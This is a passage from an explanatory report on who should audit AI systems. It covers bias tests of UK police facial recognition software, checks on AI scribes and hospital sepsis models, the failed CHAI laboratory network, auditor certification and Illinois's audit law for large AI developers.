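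Real error rates are probably higher. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, unlike much security footage, and the police database is about 100 times larger, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike.

### How the police and ministers responded

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025), published with the test that December, described the problem mildly, saying that the software was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It did not give the threshold the police use, but said that at that threshold the software found the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the groups differ in how often they are wrongly included.

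In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey report that forces successfully argued for a setting known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects. The forces' concern was real, because a minimum match score of 0.90 would have missed about 8% of the people the software could have found. But at 0.85 the software missed less than 3% and returned almost no false candidates, at least on good photographs.

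The Home Office's main defence was that a trained operator and an investigating officer look at every candidate match before anyone acts. This review should catch many mistakes, but the laboratory did not test it, and the system is designed to select the faces that look most like the person being searched for. Police chiefs reissued their training and guidance, and ministers asked the police inspectorate to examine the issue.

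The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only about a week before the test was published, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), and called it "disappointing" that nobody had told it sooner. Independent measurement does not guarantee prompt disclosure. The laboratory was independent of Cognitec, but the department responsible for the database had commissioned the test and published it about two years later.

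### The newest police tests

The Home Office had already bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of this software on the same photographs. Within a range of thresholds, the software found the right person every time and never returned a false candidate. Outside that range, its results differed between age groups or between ethnic groups and sexes.

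This is a much better result, but the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) goes too far in calling the new algorithm "without bias". Even with no errors in nearly 4,000 searches, the true error rate could be almost 0.1%, or about 20 false results in a month of police searches. The uncertainty is larger still because the searches involved only 401 people. Forces can adopt the software from 2027, more than a year after the old algorithm's bias became public. In the same announcement, ministers promised to require independent bias testing of police technology and to create a watchdog that could seek a court order against forces that break the rules.

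Police also use live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist. The laboratory's 2023 test of NEC's live software found no significant differences between groups at thresholds of 0.6 or above, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge. Essex Police then cited 0.6 as the fair setting for its own cameras, but campaigners pointed out in Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* that these ran software from a different company, Corsight. Similarity scores from different algorithms are not comparable, so Essex could not use the NEC result to judge its own system.

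In March 2026 Essex published the laboratory's test of Corsight's software, which the police's National Biometric Function had commissioned with the chief scientific adviser. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* gives results for thresholds of 50, 55 and 63, on Corsight's own scale. Differences between groups were not statistically significant at 55 and 63, but the summary does not include this finding for 50. A difference that is not statistically significant can still matter. In the Cognitec test, for example, a minimum score of 0.85 gave false candidates in 1.2% of searches for Black women and none for White people, but the laboratory had too few volunteers to rule out chance.

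### AI scribes and the missing standard

AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the notes, have no agreed standard to measure against, whereas every face recognition search has a right answer and sepsis at least has published definitions. *Who audits the AI scribe?* (Fairweather, 2026) reports that NHS England tells clinics to audit scribes' notes regularly and independently of the supplier, and has drafted 15 measures for suppliers, including how often a scribe invents or omits something. But nobody has specified how many notes to check, how often, against what, or how many errors are acceptable.

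Traditional audits of notes are a poor substitute for independent measurement. They check whether each entry is dated, signed and complete, so an AI scribe's note can pass even if the scribe has turned "no chest pain" into "chest pain". The Royal College of Physicians' 2011 guidance uses an audit of ten sets of notes as its example, but if 5% of a scribe's notes contained a serious error, an auditor who read ten would have a 60% chance of finding none.

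Auditors would also have to agree on what to count. Suppose 100 notes contain 30 mistakes, spread over 20 notes, and two of the mistakes could harm a patient. One auditor could report 30 mistakes per 100 notes, another could report that 20% of notes contain mistakes, and a third could report two dangerous mistakes per 100 notes. All three would be right, but a clinic comparing two products could easily pick the worse one if the suppliers used different counts.

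The evidence needed to check a note may also be gone. Only the recording or a full transcript shows what the patient said, and clinics may delete recordings once a clinician approves the note, unless they keep them to monitor accuracy. In July 2026 the UK's medicines regulator confirmed that AI scribes that only transcribe, summarise or draft for a clinician's review are not medical devices, so their makers have no legal duty to monitor them after sale. A clinic could still ask patients for permission to keep a random sample of recordings and have someone compare them with the notes.

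### How long a result lasts

Outside measurements tend to arrive late. The Michigan study, published in 2021, covered patients who were in hospital in 2018 and 2019. Epic released its second version in 2022, and the first large test across several health systems appeared in February 2026. By then the Michigan result no longer described Epic's current product, but it was still relevant because more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

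A model can also get worse without any update, as patients and treatments change. Bielick and colleagues cite a study that followed four models across 1.83 million records for two and a half years and found a gradual decline, most noticeable after one year.

The police database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when version 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec says that its upgrades have greatly reduced bias. The test of 5.5 cannot show whether this is true, but the laboratory could find out by running the same photographs through the new version.

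## Who should perform the audits

The National Physical Laboratory could test the police's face recognition software because it had volunteers, photographs and a government department willing to commission the work. Most hospitals and employers have no such laboratory to call on. They have to choose among several kinds of auditor, each with a serious weakness:

| Auditor | Expertise | Access | Independence | Capacity | Answers to |
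|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist firm | Deep in a few uses of AI | Whatever the client grants | Weak if a few clients supply most of its income | Small teams | Its clients |
| Large accounting firm | Strong on controls, uneven on AI | Whatever the client grants | Can afford to lose a client, but may sell it other services | Large | Clients, professional bodies, courts |
| Accreditation body | Strong on management, weak on models | Records and interviews | Moderate | Large in some sectors | Its own board, sometimes government |
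| Laboratory run by peers | Practitioners and real data | Its own data, but the vendor's model only by agreement | Weak if members build or invest in AI | Very small so far | Its members |
| Regulator or designated body | Varies widely | Legal powers | Strong for a regulator, weaker for a body the vendor pays | Usually short of staff | Government and courts |
| Public audit office | Strong on public administration | Legal right to government records | Strong | A few audits a year | The legislature |
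| Academics and civil society | Deep where they are interested | By negotiation or ingenuity | Strong if the vendor does not fund them | One project at a time | Other researchers, funders, readers |
| The deployer's own staff | Know the setting best | Fullest | Weak | Continuous | Their managers |

### Private firms and accreditation bodies

A specialist firm has usually seen the problem before. Its staff may have audited a dozen hiring tools and know where such tools tend to go wrong, which a generalist would have to learn at the client's expense. The main objection is that a small firm may depend too heavily on each client's fees to risk annoying one. In other fields, according to Brundage and colleagues, an auditor's independence is typically questioned when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. A young firm may have only three clients, but it would need at least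 ten, all paying equal fees, to stay within a 10% limit.

A large accounting firm can drop a client, and it is experienced in documenting evidence, managing conflicts of interest and signing opinions that may later be challenged in court. Accounting firms also do hands-on testing. PwC, for example, spent 520 hours testing each of two banks' applications in Singapore. But these firms also sell consulting, and a partner who hopes to win a large consulting contract has a reason to be lenient in the audit. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between the two kinds of work. They also point out that financial auditing, the profession AI auditors most often hope to copy, turned into rubber-stamping before the 2008 crisis.

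Accreditation bodies already have access to the organisations they accredit. The Joint Commission, for example, accredits US hospitals and can add questions about AI to its existing reviews. However, as with URAC's programme, these bodies assess how an organisation manages AI and do not test the tools themselves. A body such as UKAS, which accredits certifiers instead of hospitals, can check whether an auditor is competent, which a hospital choosing between two unfamiliar firms cannot easily do itself.

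### Regulators and public audit offices

A regulator can demand records, and a company cannot replace it with a friendlier one. A regulator can also act on what it finds, whereas a private auditor can only report it. The usual objection to audits by regulators is that they lack staff who understand AI. New York City's consumer department told the city council that it had no such expertise, and US officials under President Biden gave the Food and Drug Administration's shortage of staff as a reason to let industry help check medical AI. Governments can designate outside bodies to do the technical work, as the EU does with medical devices, but then the manufacturer usually chooses and pays the assessor.

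Public audit offices avoid that problem when the system belongs to the government. They report to a legislature, have a legal right to see government records and publish what they find. The Netherlands Court of Audit wrote its own criteria when it found that the government had none. An audit office can also review other agencies' checks. The New York State Comptroller found at least 17 potential violations in hiring audits where the city had found one.

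However, these offices are few and work slowly. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) states that US federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". The Dutch auditors examined nine algorithms in one audit. At that rate, covering the high-impact American systems once would take about 50 audits, and many of the systems would have changed by the end. Audit offices also cannot force anyone to follow their advice. When New York's department declined to look for violations before receiving complaints, the Comptroller could do little more than report this publicly.

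Caputo proposes that when someone challenges a decision that an agency made with AI, judges should check whether the agency had audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to its expertise. One good evaluation could then support thousands of decisions, and agencies would have a strong reason to test their systems because they would risk losing in court if they hadn't. But if an agency's own staff could do the testing, judges would be relying on a first-party check. An audit office could make these checks more trustworthy by repeating a random sample of the agencies' tests.

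### Researchers and in-house staff

Outside researchers have found some of the most important faults in this field. They showed that a health-care algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were, that Epic's first sepsis model missed two thirds of cases at Michigan, and that most large employers in New York had published no audit. They did not need a commission, and vendors could not stop them from publishing. But nobody can rely on outside researchers to audit a particular system, because they choose subjects that interest them and their funders, and they move on when the grant ends. A hospital that wanted a university to return every time the vendor updated its model would have to pay for the visits, which would make the university more like any other contractor.

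The deployer's own staff can check a system every week. They know how it is used in practice, such as how nurses use its alerts, and they can test it before it harms anyone. Amsterdam's officials stopped their own welfare model because of the results of a trial they ran themselves. But people outside the organisation give internal audits little credence, and a junior analyst may hesitate to report that the chief executive's favourite project does not work. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit teams too close to the company to provide credible assurance on their own, even when they are separate from the product teams.

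### The rise and fall of a national laboratory network

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include hospitals, technology companies and start-ups, tried to build a national network of peer-run auditing laboratories in the United States. Such laboratories seemed to combine an outsider's independence with a hospital's data and clinical knowledge. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that the plan was scrapped.

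At the end of 2023, the coalition's leaders proposed in *JAMA* that independent laboratories test AI products before hospitals buy them, much as assessors in other regulated industries test products against safety standards. Brian Anderson, the doctor who leads the coalition, talked of roughly 30 laboratories spread across the country, so that together their patients would resemble the population. The Biden administration liked the idea, and two senior health officials joined the coalition's board as non-voting members.

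Opponents focused on who would control the laboratories. In June 2024, Republican members of Congress wrote to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to ask how the laboratories would relate to its power to approve devices. They objected to the influence of companies such as Google and Microsoft, and warned against handing the agency's role to a body in which small businesses had no say. The venture capital firm a16z similarly argued that established companies would decide which start-ups could enter the market. As an investor in start-ups, a16z had an interest in saying so, but the worry was reasonable because a Microsoft executive sat on the coalition's board. Some start-ups also share revenue with the coalition instead of paying a membership fee, which would be awkward for a body that organises tests of their products.

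Both officials left the board in July 2024, but the government kept promoting the plan. In September, the deputy health secretary, Andrea Palm, announced that the government would launch a national network. Anderson said he did not know what the announcement meant. In October, about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas and were still asking who the laboratories' customers would be, who would pay, how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest, and how poorer hospitals would get the results. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

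The coalition dropped the plan early in 2025, around the start of President Trump's second term, but did not announce a change of direction until June. Even then, Anderson told members that the laboratories were "not dead". He now calls the idea a mistake. He says the coalition had assumed that doctors and nurses most wanted products tested before purchase, but learned that they were more worried about monitoring products already in use. One of the country's best-resourced hospitals told him that it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models and could not afford to oversee more. The coalition began promoting companies that help hospitals manage their AI, which, as Fierce Healthcare points out, is very different from having a third party test it.

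The coalition faced its harshest criticism in October 2025, after the plan had already failed. In a newspaper article, the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the head of the FDA, Marty Makary, accused the coalition of trying to become a "quasi-regulatory" body. They said the government would not make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories that it could not hold accountable. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., shared the article and called the coalition a "cartel". Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition soon afterwards.

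So the cartel charge cannot explain why the coalition abandoned its laboratories, although earlier hostility from Republicans may have contributed. Anderson's explanation is plausible but convenient, because a change in what customers want is less embarrassing than a plan without a budget. It also fits poorly with reports from assurance providers in other sectors that clients ask for monitoring after deployment less than any other service. Hospitals may be different, or they may want software that helps them do the monitoring themselves. The unanswered question of who would pay was probably enough to end the plan. A hospital could wait for another hospital to pay for a test and then read the result, and a vendor that paid would have wanted some say in how the laboratory ran the test.

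Smaller versions have survived. The company BeeKeeper AI lets vendors run their heart failure models in a secure environment on anonymised records from two medical schools. The American Heart Association is working with another company, Dandelion Health, on a laboratory for models that predict heart disease and related conditions. These projects cover a few diseases with fairly clear outcomes, so they need far less money and agreement than a network for judging all medical AI.

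### Central or local testing

Even a well-funded network of laboratories would have faced the objection that only local validation counts, so each hospital has to test for itself. Epic's second sepsis model needed such different thresholds at Michigan and Emory that a laboratory recommending a single threshold would have misled at least one of them.

Small hospitals are unlikely to be able to audit their own models. If a rich hospital struggles to pay for overseeing a handful of models, a rural one has little chance. It also has too few patients to measure a model's accuracy precisely. Suppose a small hospital has 25 deteriorating patients in a year and the model catches 20 of them. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 91%. If 20 such hospitals pooled their records and the model caught 400 of 500 patients, the range would narrow to 76% to 83%.

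But pooling can hide a failure at one hospital, as it can in New York's hiring audits. If the model caught only 10 of the 25 patients at one hospital and 390 of the 475 at the others, the pooled rate would still be 80%. That hospital's own records would reveal the problem, because 10 out of 25 suggests a true rate no higher than about 59%. A small local test can therefore detect a severe failure, though it is too imprecise to detect a modest one.

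Audits could be divided between a shared laboratory and individual hospitals. The laboratory can test whether a product works at all and compare it with its competitors, so that hundreds of hospitals don't each have to discover the same bad product. Each hospital can then do a short check for serious local problems, such as a blood test recorded in the wrong units. One such check, counting the alerts for 25 patients, might take an analyst a few days.

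### Regional nodes in the Nordic countries

A regional body could do both jobs for hospitals and clinics that resemble one another. *Misaligned by design* (Stummer, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for generative AI in primary care. It takes its tests from the American laboratory plan: examining datasets, trying to provoke false statements, and monitoring performance continuously. But it would give the work to "regional assurance nodes" hosted by existing bodies. National medicines agencies and the EU's notified bodies would share the work with networks of primary-care researchers, who would supply cases, clinical judgement and clinics for trials.

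Language is one reason to test close to the patient. A model that summarises written English well may do badly with a patient who speaks colloquial Finnish or uses an interpreter. Stummer and colleagues want results reported separately by language, migration background, age, number of illnesses and local deprivation, with the largest acceptable gap between groups set before testing. A model that widened an existing gap in care would fail for that reason alone. The nodes would retest after any substantial change to the product and publish failures as well as passes.

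They illustrate the need with a Swedish study of an AI scribe, which the scribe's vendor helped to report. The study covered 236,153 notes, but 138,196 of them had no record of how long the doctor spent editing. It is therefore unclear whether doctors corrected those notes elsewhere, threw them away or used them unread, which is the dangerous case. An independent node could have insisted on recording editing time from the start.

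The plan avoids two of the American network's weaknesses. Public agencies have a clearer mandate than an industry coalition, and Stummer and colleagues say where the money would come from. Vendors would pay fees into a pool when they launched or updated a product, and someone other than the vendor would assign the assessor. Public money would pay for monitoring after launch, because no vendor has a reason to fund it. The plan doesn't estimate the cost or the staff required. It could still need more staff even without a new agency, since the EU's notified bodies may already struggle to handle the assessments that the AI Act will require.

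### Three ways to improve auditors

Whoever hires an auditor needs some way to tell a good one from a bad one. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three: certifying or registering the people who do audits, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. For the hospital, a certified or registered auditor would be one who had passed an examination, a certified process would be a method for testing bias that met a standard, and an accredited firm would be one that an official body had examined.

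Certifying processes would make audits more consistent, and a British certificate based on an international standard could help firms sell abroad. But many of the relevant standards are new, and a certificate could give the impression that experts agree on a method when they do not. It could also discourage a firm from improving a method it had paid to certify. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for cybersecurity products, it took six months to a year on average, and many companies decided against it because of the price. Some practitioners also told Groves and colleagues that standards can limit what an assessment covers and achieves.

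Accrediting firms would give buyers a simple mark to look for, but it is hard to write requirements that suit all firms when one may test face recognition while another reviews hospital policies. The government thought it more feasible for now to certify that a firm has a sound system for managing its own work. This is useful, but it is little evidence that the firm's staff can find a fault in a model.

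The government chose to start with the people who do the work because it judged the market too immature for the other two routes. It decided to convene a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills auditors need, and a map of the information they need from clients. A certification or registration scheme would follow, perhaps starting with auditing, which is more mature than other kinds of assurance. The plan is modelled on the UK Cyber Security Council, which set a common professional standard for a field that lacked one. Existing certificates for AI assurance are of little help to buyers, since no organisation accredited by UKAS issues them.

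This is a sensible place to begin, because skilled auditors can adapt as methods change and will be useful under any later scheme. But the details will be difficult, and the people Groves and colleagues interviewed disagreed about who should award certificates. The researchers recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, since an auditor who understands bank lending may know nothing about social media. Research for the government by the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms mostly train auditors themselves, because outside courses are expensive and not very practical.

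Certifying auditors also doesn't change who pays them. Gujarat's regulator recertified its environmental auditors every two years, and they still reported false readings for the plants that hired them. A voluntary code of ethics is unlikely to do better unless someone can investigate complaints and bar auditors from practising.

When the government published the roadmap in September 2025, UKAS was still piloting its accreditation scheme for certifiers of AI management systems. BSI now holds that accreditation. The government also planned to open an £11 million fund for new assurance methods in spring 2026. For a hospital or employer, the programme's most useful product may be the map of information that auditors need, because a client could copy it into a purchase contract long before the first auditor qualifies.

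### Illinois orders an audit

The UK is building an AI audit profession before requiring anyone to use it, whereas Illinois has required audits first. On 6 July 2026 its governor signed a law that makes the largest AI developers commission an independent audit every year from 2028. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and reports whether it has substantially complied with the law. Within 30 days the company must publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to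 $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

Illinois requires auditors of AI developers to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have access to experts in the safety of advanced models. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that these are nearly the only qualifications required. The state has no licence or register for these auditors, and no board to discipline them. Accounting firms know how to check a company against a framework of controls but have yet to combine that skill with expertise in advanced AI. Laboratories that test models have the expertise but do not normally certify compliance. Malackowski and Malackowski run an AI assurance company, so they would benefit from the profession they call for.

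They also argue that many testing laboratories have research relationships with the developers, and that the law forbids this. This reading may be too strict. The amended bill published by the Illinois General Assembly bars an auditor if the auditor or the developer has a financial interest in the other, which does not necessarily rule out a laboratory that has only collaborated on research. A laboratory that depends on a developer's free computing credits would be a harder case.

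NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, called the audit requirement in Illinois SB 315 impossible. Its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) objected that there were no certified auditors, established methods or standards for auditing the safety of the models it covers. NetChoice asked legislators to remove the audit, or at least to study first whether anyone could do it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the task is modest. The auditor checks whether a developer followed its own published framework, not whether the framework is good enough or the model is safe.

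The reply is persuasive about feasibility. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluations of advanced AI. AstraZeneca's audit took about 2,000 hours. If ten developers each needed an audit five times as large, the work would occupy about 50 people for a year. That is a lot for a small field, but accounting firms could supply many of them, since much of the work is reading records and interviewing staff.

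An audit that is easy to carry out may also be easy to pass. For example, if a developer promises only that it "may" consult outside experts, no auditor can find that it broke the promise. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights acknowledges this problem, and wants developers to make concrete commitments and other states to set minimum standards for them. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. The amended bill forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again still has an incentive to reach the result the developer wants.

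When the EU faced a similar shortage of standards and assessors, it postponed its rules. Illinois instead set a date and left auditors to prepare for it. An approaching deadline creates demand, which auditors need in order to train staff and improve their methods. But New York's hiring law also created demand without defining what a good audit is, and some auditors supplied random numbers. Illinois could reduce that risk by issuing guidance before 2028 on what an adequate audit involves. Even from a good audit under the Illinois law, a hospital would learn little about a medical product built on one of these models, because a developer can manage the risk of biological weapons well and still sell a model that makes up symptoms.

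### Loosening the client's grip

Most proposals to make auditors more independent change who pays or chooses them. Brundage and colleagues list several possible payers: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry-wide levy, or the businesses that buy AI for high-stakes uses. They do not recommend one, because there is little evidence beyond the Gujarat experiment. However, they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, before the industry grew used to choosing its own auditors.

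Having buyers pay for audits deserves more attention in sectors such as health care. If 200 hospitals that use the same product each paid $3,000 a year, they could fund ten audits at $60,000 each. The hospitals want to know the truth about the product, at least before they have bought it, and none of them would pay enough to control the auditor. However, a hospital that did not contribute could still read the results. A public health service or a large purchasing group could solve this problem by collecting the money from all its members.

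A regulator's pool suits compulsory audits better than voluntary ones, because a voluntary client could withdraw if it were assigned a strict auditor. Illinois law already lets the state divide its administrative costs among the large developers. If legislators changed the law, the state could collect the auditors' fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself.

Other safeguards can help where the client still pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, and suggest making them sign their findings, which research on financial audits has linked to better work. When a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion instead of just noting a gap. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" that could remove an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that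 oversees the auditors of American public companies. Such a body would be most useful if it also repeated some of the tests, as the back-checks in Gujarat did. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from a larger market for audits, but most of these rules would make their work harder.

### Who controls the equipment

An auditor who chooses the questions and takes no money from the vendor can still depend on it for access to the model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* distinguishes two kinds of control. Design authority means deciding what to test, how to score it and how to present the findings. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test requires. An auditor with only design authority may plan an excellent test but be unable to run it if the vendor cancels the account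 it requires.

The researchers applied this distinction to 12 African projects that evaluated AI or assessed how others evaluate it. They rated African teams that designed the work but relied on outsiders' infrastructure as partly independent at most. One such team built a test in African languages but depended on free credits from OpenAI to run it. Only two teams were highly independent. Sunbird AI in Uganda paid for its computing with a grant, and a South African group used its universities' machines and some rented ones. Neither needed much computing power. Sunbird's study took about 20 hours on a high-end chip.

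The pattern also appeared when government AI institutes from ten members of an international network tested models together. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the institutes leading the exercise ran and scored them. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute knew Kiswahili best but did not control the scoring tools. Canada had a similar role to Kenya's, so national wealth does not fully explain who ran the tests. The documents do not show whether either country wanted to do more.

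The link between infrastructure and independence is partly a matter of definition, because the researchers count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of being independent, but it still matters in practice for sector audits. The University of Michigan could test Epic's sepsis model on its own terms because it had its own patients and records. PwC could write test questions for UOB's chatbot but could not see the bank's real ones. A hospital that hires an auditor should therefore settle in the contract where the tests will run, who keeps the test cases, and whether the auditor can repeat the tests after an update without the vendor's permission. A regional laboratory with its own computers and records would have this control from the start.

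### Matching the auditor to the job

The right auditor depends mainly on who suffers from a mistake, who can see it, and how many organisations use the same system:

| Situation | Best choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital model whose misses show within days | The hospital's staff, after a test by a shared or regional laboratory | Staff see the outcomes, and the laboratory has enough cases to measure accuracy |
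| Software that many buyers use on similar inputs, such as X-rays or photographs | A national or non-profit laboratory, with public or pooled money | One test serves every buyer, and the laboratory can keep its images secret from vendors |
| Hiring software | A specialist firm that a regulator assigns and a pool pays | Rejected applicants cannot see the errors, and the employer has little reason to look |
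| A bank's credit model | The bank's validators for accuracy, an outsider for fairness | The bank loses money on bad loans but may not notice the good borrowers it rejects |
| A government system | The agency's own testers, with a public audit office repeating a sample | The audit office can demand records and does not need the agency's business |
| An organisation's management of AI | An accredited certifier or an accounting firm | The work consists largely of checking records and procedures |
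| A developer under Illinois's law | An accounting firm working with model-testing specialists | Neither has all the skills, and one lead auditor can take responsibility for both |
| Harm that nobody in charge will investigate | Academics, journalists or civil society | They can start without a commission |

Some of these auditors do not exist yet in most places. An employer in New York has no regulator to assign it a firm, so it must choose one itself. It can still publish the contract, agree in advance to release the result, and let the auditor decide which applicants to count. A hospital without a regional laboratory can ask neighbouring hospitals that use the same product to share the cost of one good test.

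An outside auditor should test the hospital's deterioration model before the purchase and again after a major update, when the results could change what the hospital buys or how it sets the threshold. Between those audits, a nurse and an analyst who review the model's missed patients every month will probably find more than an auditor who visits once a year. The nurse and analyst should send their figures to someone who did not choose the model.
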